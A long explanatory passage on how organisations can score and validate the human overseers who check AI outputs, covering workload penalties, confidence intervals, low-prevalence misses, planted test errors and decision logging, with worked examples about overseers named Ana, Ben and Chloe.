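The ratio ranks Ana first for oversight, although she checks nothing. Her additive score of 0.40 comes entirely from the AI, and dividing it by her small workload gives a high ratio. Rescaling the scores before dividing, so that accepting every output scores 0, fixes this. The rescaled scores are 0 for Ana, 0.10 for Ben and 0.25 for Chloe, and dividing these by TLX/100 gives 0, 0.14 and 0.56.

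Even then, the ratio favours people who do very little. Suppose Ana looked only at the most suspicious outputs, caught three of the 20 errors without any false overrides, and had a Raw TLX of 25. Her rescaled score would be 0.15 and her ratio 0.60, slightly above Chloe's, but she would have left 17 errors uncorrected, compared with Chloe's four.

Dividing also requires a workload scale with a true zero, which the NASA Task Load Index doesn't clearly have, since even people who only wait score above 0. The choice of zero can change the ranking. If the scale started at 50 instead of 0, each workload score would be 50 points higher and Chloe's original ratio would overtake Ana's. *Integrated learning*, a study of trainee teachers' knowledge, sets its zero arbitrarily. It adds 3 to the data to avoid negative efficiency scores, then divides standardised learning results by standardised learning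 time.

Another problem is that when scores are negative, a higher workload raises the ratio. With ten points lost per misclassification, Ana's additive score is −0.10 and her ratio is −0.50. If her workload doubled and nothing else changed, her ratio would rise to −0.25.

A ratio makes more sense with time, which does have a true zero, as Matthews and colleagues note. Errors caught per hour is easy to understand and can help an employer decide where an extra hour of checking would do the most good. It should apply only to people who meet a minimum detection rate.

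### Subtracting a workload penalty

Another option is to deduct points for workload:

*score − λ × TLX/100*

The weight λ (lambda) is the amount deducted for a Raw TLX of 100. Ana passes Ben when

*0.40 − 0.20λ > 0.46 − 0.70λ*

which is true once λ exceeds 0.12. She passes Chloe once λ exceeds 0.6. Ben never passes Chloe.

These values are easier to judge when converted into errors. With the weights used here, getting one more case wrong lowers a score by 0.03. A 25-point rise in Raw TLX lowers the score by the same amount if λ is 0.12, as does a five-point rise if λ is 0.6. An employer who would rather have one more wrong decision in 200 than make the work five points more demanding should therefore use a λ of at least 0.6. That employer would then have no reason to prefer Chloe's checking to Ana's not checking, which few employers in medicine would accept.

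Some researchers avoid choosing λ by standardising both measures. *Better together?*, a study of learning alone and in groups, uses the formula

*E = (P − R) / √2*

Here P is performance and R is perceived cognitive load, each measured in standard deviations from the group's average. For the three overseers, this gives about 0.05 for Ana, −0.80 for Ben and 0.75 for Chloe. Standardising still sets a weight, because it treats one standard deviation of accuracy as equal to one of workload. In this example, that is the same as setting λ to about 0.30. Like min-max scaling, standardising also makes each person's result depend on who else is in the group.

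Combining workload and accuracy by division can give very different scores from combining them by subtraction. *Cognitive efficiency* (2012) applied two models of efficiency to the same problem-solving results, one a ratio and the other a difference between standardised scores, and the two sets of scores were uncorrelated. *Conceptions of Efficiency* (2010), which compares three such models, recommends using several measures in the same study.

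A penalty suits decisions about how to design the work, where someone has to trade accuracy against effort and can explain how much weight each gets. It is a poor basis for judging individuals because they rate their own workload. With λ at 0.2, Ben could raise his score by 0.10 just by reporting a workload of 20 instead of 70. He would have to avoid more than three misclassifications to gain as much through accuracy.

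### A penalty that scores the AI system

The Agentic Oversight Index, which *Avatar Intelligence* proposes for personal AI agents, also subtracts a penalty, but it scores the agent and not the person overseeing it:

*AOI = U − λP*

U is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, converted to a scale from −1 to 1. P is the burden on the human overseeing the agent, divided by the burden of doing the same task without an agent. The oversight burden combines how often the human intervenes, how long they supervise, how complex their decisions are and how much accountability they carry. A P of 0 means the agent needs no oversight, and a P above 1 means it creates more work than it saves.

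Suppose an agent has a U of 0.7 and λ is 0.5. If it needs a fifth of the human effort that the task would take without it, its index is 0.6. If it needs 20% more effort than the task would take without it, its index is 0.1. The index has no lower limit, so it keeps falling as the agent requires more human effort.

*Avatar Intelligence* gives two reasons for subtracting the burden instead of dividing by it. A ratio would grow without limit as the burden approached zero, and a burden should count against a weak agent as well as a strong one. Dividing fails on weak agents because a larger burden moves a negative score closer to zero, which is why doubling Ana's workload "improved" her ratio.

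Deducting points for human effort would be unfair to an overseer such as Ben, but it is fair to an agent's designers, who can make the agent more reliable or its requests clearer. If a user approves everything without reading it, the burden is very low, so the index will be too high unless someone measures the agent's errors independently of that user's impression. The paper is a position paper and doesn't apply the index to any actual agent.

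### Counting the same work twice

The Agentic Oversight Index counts human effort only in P, never in the agent's running costs. A score for overseers should also count human effort only once. Chloe's score of 0.55 already includes a deduction of 0.11 for the senior reviewer's time spent on her 44 needless escalations, on top of the correct calls she forgoes by escalating. Suppose those escalations also raise the *reviewer's* Raw TLX by 20 points, and the employer deducts another 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04 from Chloe's score for this. Her score would fall to 0.51, and she would be penalized twice for the same reviews.

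The employer should apply only one of the two deductions. The overseer scores 0.55 with the deduction for needless escalations and 0.62 with the deduction for the reviewer's workload. Her own workload is separate because it doesn't include the reviewer's effort. But escalating probably makes her own work easier, so a workload penalty based only on her ratings would shrink when she escalates, partly offsetting the deduction for needless escalations.

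Errors raise the same issue. If Ben overruled some correct outputs because he was rushed, he has already lost points for those false overrides. A workload penalty justified by the risk of errors would take off points for them again. Kaza and colleagues' cost formula counts workload only through its effect on error rates and adds a separate amount for each referral. They set this amount to zero in their experiment.

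A workload penalty is therefore justified only by harms that the error count leaves out, such as exhaustion or staff quitting. Some evidence of these harms comes from a survey of 1,488 US workers by the consultancy BCG, described in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that workers whose AI tasks needed more oversight described 14% more mental effort and 12% more mental fatigue. Of those who reported "brain fry", the survey's term for mental fatigue from AI use, 34% intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the others. These are self-reports from a single survey, and they don't show that oversight caused the fatigue or that fatigue made people want to leave.

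### Setting a workload limit

The remaining option is to set a workload limit and choose the most accurate way of working within it. With a limit of 60, Ben's way of working is excluded and Chloe's is the most accurate of the rest. With a limit of 40, only Ana's qualifies, so a workload limit also needs a minimum standard for catching errors.

A penalty can be used to enforce a limit on workload. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns which cases to give a person whose accuracy first rises as they warm up and then falls as they tire. The designer sets a range for the person's share of the cases, such as 55% to 65%. During training, the algorithm penalises the system whenever the share leaves this range and raises the penalty until the share stays inside it, so the designer doesn't have to choose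 the penalty. The experiments used simulated human performance, so they don't show where real people's limits are.

The lower end of that range is useful too. A person who gets too few cases can't contribute much, and an overseer who reports almost no workload may have stopped checking. An employer could treat a very low workload rating as a reason to look at the detection rate. The rating alone wouldn't prove carelessness, since some cases are easy.

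Employers can't take a workload limit straight from published averages. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews studies that used a set of simulated cockpit tasks. In 19 articles, the average NASA Task Load Index score was 25.3 for the low-load version and 62.8 for the hard one. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 on the low-load version and from 45 to 77 on the hard one, so Chloe's 45 could have come from either. Employers would do better to test their own overseers at several caseloads, as Kaza and colleagues did with radar operators, and set the limit below the point where detection starts to fall. They can then state the limit in cases per hour, which is harder to misreport than a rating.

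A workload limit suits work where exhaustion is unacceptable however good the results, and it makes the employer responsible for workload. Suppose an organisation adds a maximum Raw TLX of 60 to the minimum standards described earlier, which only Ben met. Ben's score is above 60, so nobody passes. His checking still meets every accuracy standard, so his employer should give him fewer cases or a better screen before asking him to change how he works.

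## Checking that the score measures oversight

An organisation can calculate a score correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Ben's result might reflect how easy his cases were or how good his screen is, and not how well he checks. Validation means finding out, and it takes five steps:

1. Check that experts agree on the right answers.
2. Check that overseers get similar scores when they repeat the test.
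3. Check that the score separates groups known to differ.
4. Compare the score with other measures.
5. Check that higher scores go with less harm.

The order matters because each step depends on the ones before it. For instance, if the answer key is unreliable, nobody can tell whether an unstable score comes from the overseer or the key.

### Agreement on the right answers

Two experts should decide separately whether each AI output is right, without seeing what the overseer did. The share of cases on which they agree looks impressive when errors are rare, even if they are guessing. Two experts who each label a random 10% of outputs as wrong will agree on 82% of them, because both choose "right" 81% of the time and both choose "wrong" 1% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

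*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

If the experts agree on 90% of outputs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, which is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

A few disputed labels can change the results considerably. Suppose a second expert thinks that Ben was right in four of his 12 false overrides. By this expert's labels, the AI made 24 errors, Ben caught 18 of them, and he made 186 correct calls. Ana's correct calls fall from 180 to 176, so Ben's lead over her grows from two to ten. The score fails this first step if the choice of expert changes which overseer scores higher, or if the experts disagree with each other about as often as the overseers disagree with them.

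Open-ended tasks make agreement harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent that operates a web browser, with 12 participants in each. One task in the first study was to find every tuna appetizer on a recipe website. Of ten attempts, five were wrong, one was fully correct, and three gave reasonable answers that the researchers hadn't anticipated. One participant noticed an error but considered the result good enough. Participants also changed their minds about what they wanted while the agent was working.

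A tester can prevent some of these disputes by writing down the requirements before the agent starts. Leaving out the cases that experts still dispute makes the score more reliable, but it also makes the test easier than the job, so the tester should report how many they left out.

### Repeatability

If the score measures a lasting ability, each overseer should get similar scores on two comparable sets of cases. If one person's two scores typically differ as much as the scores of two different people, the score is mostly noise.

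Making two sets of tasks comparable is difficult. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the study of people overseeing an AI coding agent, each of the 36 participants completed six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the silent defect in 75% of attempts at the easiest task and 8% of attempts at the hardest. A pilot with six people hadn't revealed this gap. With only one or two defects per person, a score would depend heavily on which tasks someone got.

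Practice also affects scores. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-round results. The previous task may matter too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence. A tester can guard against both effects by shuffling the cases and having half the overseers take the two sets in reverse order.

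### What 20 errors can show

Chance would affect Ben's score even if the two sets were perfectly matched. He caught 14 of 20 errors, a detection rate of 0.70, but someone with a long-run rate of 0.60 or 0.80 could easily do the same. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the result reasonably well. The method behind it produces a range containing the true rate in about 95% of tests. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

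*[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)*

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of errors in the test and *z* is 1.96. For Ben, the middle of the interval is 0.796/1.192 = 0.67, and it extends 0.223/1.192 = 0.19 on either side. His long-run detection rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.85. He might miss half of all errors or only one in seven.

Narrowing the interval takes many more errors, and therefore many more cases:

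| Errors in the test | 95% interval if the overseer catches 70% | Cases needed if 10% of outputs are wrong | Cases needed if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Twenty errors are enough to identify someone who approves everything. Ana caught none, so her interval is 0 to 0.16, far below Ben's. But twenty errors are too few to rank Ben and Chloe, because Chloe flagged 18 and her interval of 0.70 to 0.97 overlaps with his.

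Ben and Chloe may differ in skill even though their intervals overlap. They checked the same cases, so comparing them directly is more precise. That comparison depends only on the errors that one of them flagged and the other missed. Suppose Chloe flagged all 14 errors that Ben caught, plus four more. If they were equally good overseers, four differences would all favour the same person one time in eight. An employer shouldn't promote or discipline anyone based on that result.

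False-override rates are more precise because there are more right outputs than errors. Ben overruled 12 of 180 right outputs, for an interval of 0.04 to 0.11. Conclusions about a whole team or a new screen are also safer than conclusions about one person. Ten overseers who each see 20 errors provide 200 decisions, although these give less information than 200 independent observations if everyone misses the same few hard cases.

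### Groups that should score differently

The third step is to score groups whose ability to oversee clearly differs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This is what one would expect if fixing defects measures effective oversight, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

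Years in the job may be a poor way to choose the groups. Researchers from Ohio State University write in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. If veterans and newcomers get the same scores, the score may not measure oversight well, or the veterans may be no better at it.

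A tester can avoid this ambiguity by controlling how much people are able to check. One group is told to check every output and given enough time to do it, while the other has to decide within a few seconds. If both groups get similar scores on a measure of checking, the measure isn't working.

The additive score does poorly on this kind of test. When it deducts one point per misclassification and half a point per needless escalation, Ana gets 0.80 and Chloe 0.63, although Ana checks nothing. These scores may fairly reflect which way of working costs the organisation less, but they are a bad measure of who is better at spotting errors. An organisation has to decide whether the score should measure cost or skill at spotting errors before it can validate the score.

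### Confidence and activity as substitutes

The fourth step compares the score with other measures. The score should correlate with how well the same people find errors in a separate set of cases, since using the same cases for both would automatically produce a correlation. If it correlates more strongly with things that merely accompany checking, such as confidence or the number of clicks, it is measuring the wrong thing.

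*Looks Fine to Me* shows how far these measures can diverge. The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight and measured each on the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result:

| Kind of oversight | How they measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Participants' ratings of their confidence and thoroughness | Confidence was 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix the defect |
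| Behavioural | Actions such as inspecting code, running tests and questioning the agent | In 65 tasks, participants did more than the one required check |
| Effective | Whether the participant fixed the defect | They fixed it in 28 tasks |

By activity, oversight succeeded 92% of the time. By results, it succeeded 39% of the time.

When participants failed to fix a defect, it was usually because their checks couldn't have exposed it. In one task, the agent's code for adding up a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Across the 71 tasks, participants examined a risk specific to the task in 40 and produced evidence capable of revealing the defect in 35. They recognised the defect in 30 of those and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects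 in other ways.

Some of the substitutes did correlate with success. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though part of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats keystrokes as a sign of diligence could therefore favour the wrong people. Eye movements and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish successes from failures.

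Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed, on a five-point scale. But participants who generally rated themselves highly didn't spend more time or run more tests than those who gave themselves low ratings. An employer could reasonably ask Ben which of his batches he checked least carefully, but shouldn't use such ratings to compare him with Chloe.

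People can also become more confident without getting better at finding errors. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether an agent's answers were right. Each person judged four answers with the standard display, a long list of the agent's actions with screenshots. They judged four others with a new display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the evidence. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

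| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they spotted a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants made 37 correct judgments out of 48 with the new display and 35 with the old one, too small a difference to mean much. The published averages also imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers. With the new display, they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green check marks beside completed requirements may have contributed, since a check mark appeared even when the agent was mistaken about having met the requirement.

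With 12 participants, these estimates are all imprecise, and the confidence interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero. Even so, a company that evaluated the new display by speed and confidence would have considered it a success.

### Adjusting for how often the AI is wrong

A score that passes these four steps in a test may still give a misleading picture of live work if the AI is wrong more often in the test. Testers often include extra errors because they need enough of them to measure detection. Suppose the AI is wrong on 10% of Ben's test cases but only 1% of live cases, and he keeps missing 30% of wrong outputs and overruling 6.7% of right ones. His live error rate would be

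*(0.30 × 1%) + (0.067 × 99%) = 0.3% + 6.6% = 6.9%*

Accepting every output would be wrong in only 1% of cases. Ben does slightly better than Ana in the test, but on live work he would get almost seven times as many cases wrong. If all errors are equally serious, his checking reduces the number of errors only when more than about 8.7% of outputs are wrong.

The reweighting described earlier builds this correction into the score. It weights each kind of output by its share of live work divided by its share of the test, which gives 1%/10% = 0.1 for wrong outputs and 99%/90% = 1.1 for right ones.

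| Ben's errors | Count in the test | Weight | Reweighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| False overrides | 12 | 1.1 | 13.2 |
| **Total** | **18** | | **13.8, or 6.9% of 200** |

These weights are separate from the points an organisation deducts for each kind of error, and those deductions still apply afterwards. Per 1,000 live cases, Ben would prevent seven misses and introduce 66 false overrides. His checking would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about nine times as bad as a false override, and missing a bleed in the brain may well be that bad.

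Reweighting requires an estimate of the live error rate, which is also uncertain. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen live outputs and find three errors, the 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. Ben would get more cases wrong than Ana anywhere in that range. Other conclusions may not hold across the whole range, so it is best to repeat the calculation at both ends.

### When errors are rare

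Reweighting also assumes that people flag the same share of wrong outputs, and the same share of right ones, in both settings. Research on visual search, where people look for targets such as weapons in X-rayed bags, suggests they don't. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of 40% or more among untrained people when at most one image in ten contained a target.

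Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, review earlier work that attributes it mainly to a shift in the criterion, with little change in sensitivity (d′). People who rarely see a target want more evidence before they report one, and they may also stop searching sooner. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices.

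Suppose this happens to Ben on live work. His sensitivity stays the same, but he becomes more reluctant to intervene and misses half of all wrong outputs instead of 30%. Signal detection theory then predicts that he would overrule only about 2.1% of right outputs. The table shows what this would mean for 10,000 live cases, 100 of them wrong:

| | Misses | False overrides | Share of cases he gets wrong |
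|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates as in the test | 30 | 660 | 6.9% |
| More reluctant to intervene | 50 | about 210 | 2.6% |

Reweighting Ben's test results would predict too few misses and far too many false overrides. He gets fewer cases wrong overall, so the change isn't necessarily carelessness. It does harm only if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false override. Still, an organisation that relied on the test would believe he catches 70% of errors when he catches 50%.

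We don't know how large the shift would be in oversight, partly because it depends on feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the shift appeared only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Being told repeatedly that nothing was wrong seems to make people expect nothing to be wrong. In some classification tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report the rare category. Many overseers get little feedback at work, which might protect them from the shift.

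However, knowing that errors are rare may be enough to make people miss them. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. During the main part, the students got no feedback, but the researchers told them what share of the cells in each block was cancerous. When the share was 10%, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

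When Epping and colleagues combined the answers of seven students by majority vote, the miss rate went up, because a majority is usually wrong when each member is wrong more than half the time. In their field experiment on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the unlabelled cells were cancerous, workers missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images were cancerous than when only 20% were.

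A test with planted errors can improve the performance it is supposed to measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planting extra targets, with feedback, made people better at finding the real ones. A sensible compromise is to measure d′ in a test with many errors, then estimate the criterion from a longer run at the live error rate. If the two runs give very different detection rates, the organisation should use the rate from the longer run.

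### The overseer's skill and the system's design

An overseer's results also depend on the system they work with. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people oversee AI agents carrying out tasks on live websites. They compared four strategies, which differed in how the person and the agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often people encountered a problematic action than on whether they corrected it. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people didn't get correspondingly better at intervening once such an action was visible.

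Suppose an agent takes 20 problematic actions per 100 tasks under one strategy and 10 under another, and overseers correct half of them in both cases. That leaves 10 uncorrected actions under the first strategy and 5 under the second. A score based on the final outcome would make the second group of overseers look twice as good, although they are no better at correcting problems and the designer deserves the credit for the difference. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the number of problematic actions separately from the share corrected.

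The quality of the AI's advice can matter even more. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten past intensive-care cases. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Better performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for those who weren't. Participants worked under four conditions: without AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both.

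The researchers report in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% means that participants no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger fall means that they worried more about the non-emergencies. Adding the notes to the predictions made no significant difference. Rayo, one of the researchers, said that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the notes had.

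The same nurse could therefore score very well or very badly depending on the AI, and an average would hide this. If the AI's predictions were highly accurate for nine patients in ten and badly misleading for the tenth, the figures above imply an average improvement of roughly 40%, even though the nurse's judgment of the tenth patient would be worse than useless. The researchers recommend testing people together with the AI and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. They developed this testing method themselves, but the size of the effect supports their recommendation.

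A better AI doesn't always lead to better decisions. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which recruiters who knew they had a poor AI outperformed those with a good one. The recruiters with the poor AI spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with the better AI moved faster and delegated more.

An organisation can separate skill from design by having the same people use each system on matched cases. Suppose that, over many cases, Ben catches 70% of errors with his current screen and 85% with a new one, while a colleague catches 50% and 65%. Ben is 20 percentage points better than his colleague on either screen, and the new screen adds 15 points for both. If the colleague instead did better than Ben on the new screen, neither would be the better overseer in general. The score would still describe how well each person works with a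 particular screen, but the organisation couldn't use it to predict how they would do after an upgrade.

Most organisations can't run such an experiment for every change. They can at least avoid comparing people who use different systems, and start a new baseline whenever the AI or the screen changes.

### Harm avoided

The last step is to check whether overseers with higher scores go on to prevent more harm. The studies described above measured how well people did a task but didn't track any harm that followed. This check requires scoring overseers in one period and recording the harm from their cases in a later one, including harm from false overrides.

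Serious harm is usually too rare for this to work with individuals. Ben misses six errors per 200 cases. If one miss in 50 injures someone, his misses would cause about six injuries in 10,000 cases. An overseer who misses half as many errors would have about three, and that difference could easily be chance. Comparing whole departments or hospitals is more realistic. Experts can also rate how much harm each miss and false override would probably have done. This provides more data, but it measures expert opinion instead of actual harm.

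The comparison can also be misleading if managers give the hardest cases to their best overseers. Those overseers' cases may then lead to more harm than the easy cases given to weaker colleagues. Assigning cases at random solves this where it is safe and practical. Otherwise, analysts have to compare cases of similar difficulty.

Incident reports can also be misleading because they include only harm that somebody noticed. A department that never looks for missed errors will have few on file. The organisation should therefore follow up a random sample of each overseer's cases, including accepted outputs that nobody has complained about.

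If overseers with high scores let through as much harm as those with low scores, over enough comparable cases to reveal a difference, the organisation should stop using the score to judge people. Some of its components may still be useful. A detection rate could predict harm well even if the composite score doesn't, perhaps because the composite gives too much weight to needless escalations.

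## Using the score on live work

Live work, unlike a test, has no right answers prepared in advance. The right answers may become known months later or never, and whether they do can depend on what the overseer decided. Suppose a lender's AI recommends approving or refusing loans, and the right decision is to approve the people who would repay.

| AI recommends | Overseer | Result | What the lender learns |
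|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Accepts | Loan granted | Repayment means a correct call, default a miss |
| Approve | Overrules | Loan refused | Nothing |
| Refuse | Accepts | Loan refused | Nothing |
| Refuse | Overrules | Loan granted | Repayment means a correct call, default a false override |

An overseer who refused every applicant would have no recorded errors, so a score that uses only known repayments rewards refusing. The lender could grant a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. That is expensive, and a hospital can't leave a random share of suspected bleeds untreated.

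### Reviewing a random sample

The simplest remedy is to have a second person decide a random sample of cases again. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, where the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it, from parallel review, where two people judge independently. Parallel review is better for scoring, because seeing Ben's answer may influence the second reviewer to agree with it.

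Finding misses this way takes a lot of reviewing. Ben accepted 174 of his 200 outputs, and six of those he accepted were wrong, so a reviewer would find one miss for every 29 accepted outputs. If only 1% of outputs were wrong and Ben flagged wrong and correct outputs at the same rates as before, a reviewer would find one miss for about every 310 accepted outputs.

The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the AI's confidence is low. The scorer then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If reviewers recheck half of the low-confidence outputs and a twentieth of the rest, each miss they find counts as 2 among the low-confidence outputs and as 20 among the rest.

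As the EDPS warns, sampling finds errors only after they have taken effect. People whose cases nobody samples get no correction. A second review is also only an opinion, so two loan officers can agree that an applicant wouldn't have repaid and both be wrong.

### Planting known errors

Planted cases avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the answer. Airports routinely use software called threat image projection, which inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports that this happens on about 1–4% of images. Security officers, known as screeners, learn whether they caught the threat, and the software records their hit rate. At many airports, EU rules require screeners below a minimum hit rate to retrain and pass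 a test before they resume screening.

Planted threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from a European airport. They considered 34% unrealistic, because the threat was oddly placed or because no terrorist would hide it there. One image, for example, showed a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for threats inside bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray. Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the hit rate, which averaged 88% at this airport, probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch. Comparisons between screeners are more trustworthy, because those who do better on planted threats also do better on a certification test.

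Buser checked planted-threat results against covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real threat through the checkpoint. She concluded that the results can be a reliable and valid measure, but that each screener needs around 100 planted threats to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 means perfectly consistent scores. At the usual planting rates, a screener would have to check 2,500 to 10,000 bags to see that many. An overseer who checks 50 cases a day would need 50 to 200 working days to check the same number of cases.

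Planting errors more often would produce a score sooner, but people find errors more easily when errors are common. For this reason, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, spread 50 positive and 50 negative cases over nine months of normal work at a hospital's breast-screening service. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than six of them did later, when they read all 100 cases with cancers common. An organisation has to decide whether it is planting cases to keep people alert or to estimate what they miss on an ordinary day.

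*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests two ways to plant errors in AI outputs. One is to alter an output, which is easy to do in bulk, but the result may not resemble a natural mistake. The other is to reuse a past AI error that someone corrected. These errors are realistic, but the supply is limited and excludes every error that nobody has caught, so detection rates on reused errors are probably too high.

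Someone also has to withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it. This is easy for an image on a screener's monitor and much harder for a diagnosis that other staff can read in a patient's file.

### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes the truth emerges later, but a bad outcome doesn't always mean that the reviewer made a mistake. In breast screening, some women learn that they have cancer after a normal mammogram but before the next one is due. Peeters, Verbeek and colleagues re-examined the mammograms for 158 such cancers in *The occurrence of interval cancers in the Nijmegen screening programme* (1989). Only 26% were misses, caused by the reader or a technical fault. In 58%, the earlier mammogram had no suspicious signs, and the remaining 16% didn't show up on a mammogram even at diagnosis.

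Re-examination also leaves room for judgment. *The detectability of breast cancer by screening mammography* (Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and Zappa, 1995) reviewed the earlier mammograms of 134 patients, which had been read as clear. It classed 12% as screening errors and another 26% as showing "minimal signs". The error rate is 12% or 38%, depending on whether a reader should have acted on minimal signs. Reviewers who know that cancer followed may also notice signs they would have passed over at the time, so it is best to mix the old images with normal ones and not tell reviewers which are which.

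By the time outcomes are known, the organisation may have replaced the AI or changed the screen, so outcomes give overseers little useful feedback. They are more useful for checking the answers reviewers gave earlier. The organisation can use planted errors to measure the detection rate and double review to measure the false-override rate.

### What to log

None of this works unless the organisation records each decision as it happens. Here is how one of Chloe's escalations might look if she were checking CT scans:

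| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| AI output | "No bleed", 71% confidence, version 3.2 | Whether the AI was wrong, and whether an update changed the results |
| Overseer's first view | "Unsure" | Whether the AI changed her mind |
| Action | Escalated | How to classify the case |
| Time | 10:42, after four minutes, with 12 cases waiting | Whether she was rushed |
| Reason | Faint shadow on a blurred image | Whether she had good reason to escalate |
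| Recipient | Senior radiologist, who answered "bleed" at 11:15 | Whether the review helped |
| Final outcome | Bleed, confirmed by a scan two days later | Who was right |

The log should also mark planted cases in a field that overseers can't see. It should record where the final answer came from, because a follow-up scan is better evidence than a colleague's opinion.

The EDPS suggests asking overseers for a first view on tasks that aren't urgent. It also suggests that they may need to explain why they reject an output. But if only rejections need an explanation, accepting takes less typing, which biases overseers toward accepting. Asking for a brief reason on a random share of accepted outputs reduces this bias.

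### Reading the log

A rising score can hide worsening oversight. Suppose Chloe checks another 200 cases, again with 20 wrong outputs, after a manager complains about her escalations:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 60 | 25 |
| of which needless | 44 | 15 |
| Misses | 2 | 7 |
| False overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Correct calls | 152 | 176 |
| Additive score, 1 point lost per misclassification | 0.63 | 0.80 |
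| Additive score, 10 points lost per misclassification | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Needless escalations lose half a point in both scores. Chloe's score under the lighter penalty has improved a great deal, although she now misses seven errors instead of two. The manager should look at both counts before congratulating her. With only 20 errors in each period, some of the change could be chance, so the manager should also check whether it continues.

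The same pattern can have an innocent or a worrying cause, and other parts of the log help to tell them apart:

| Pattern | Innocent cause | Worrying cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer overrides | The AI improved | Overseers stopped checking | Detection of planted errors |
| Fewer escalations, more misses | The cases got harder | Overseers keep cases they can't judge | Reasons, queue length and recent changes to the penalties |
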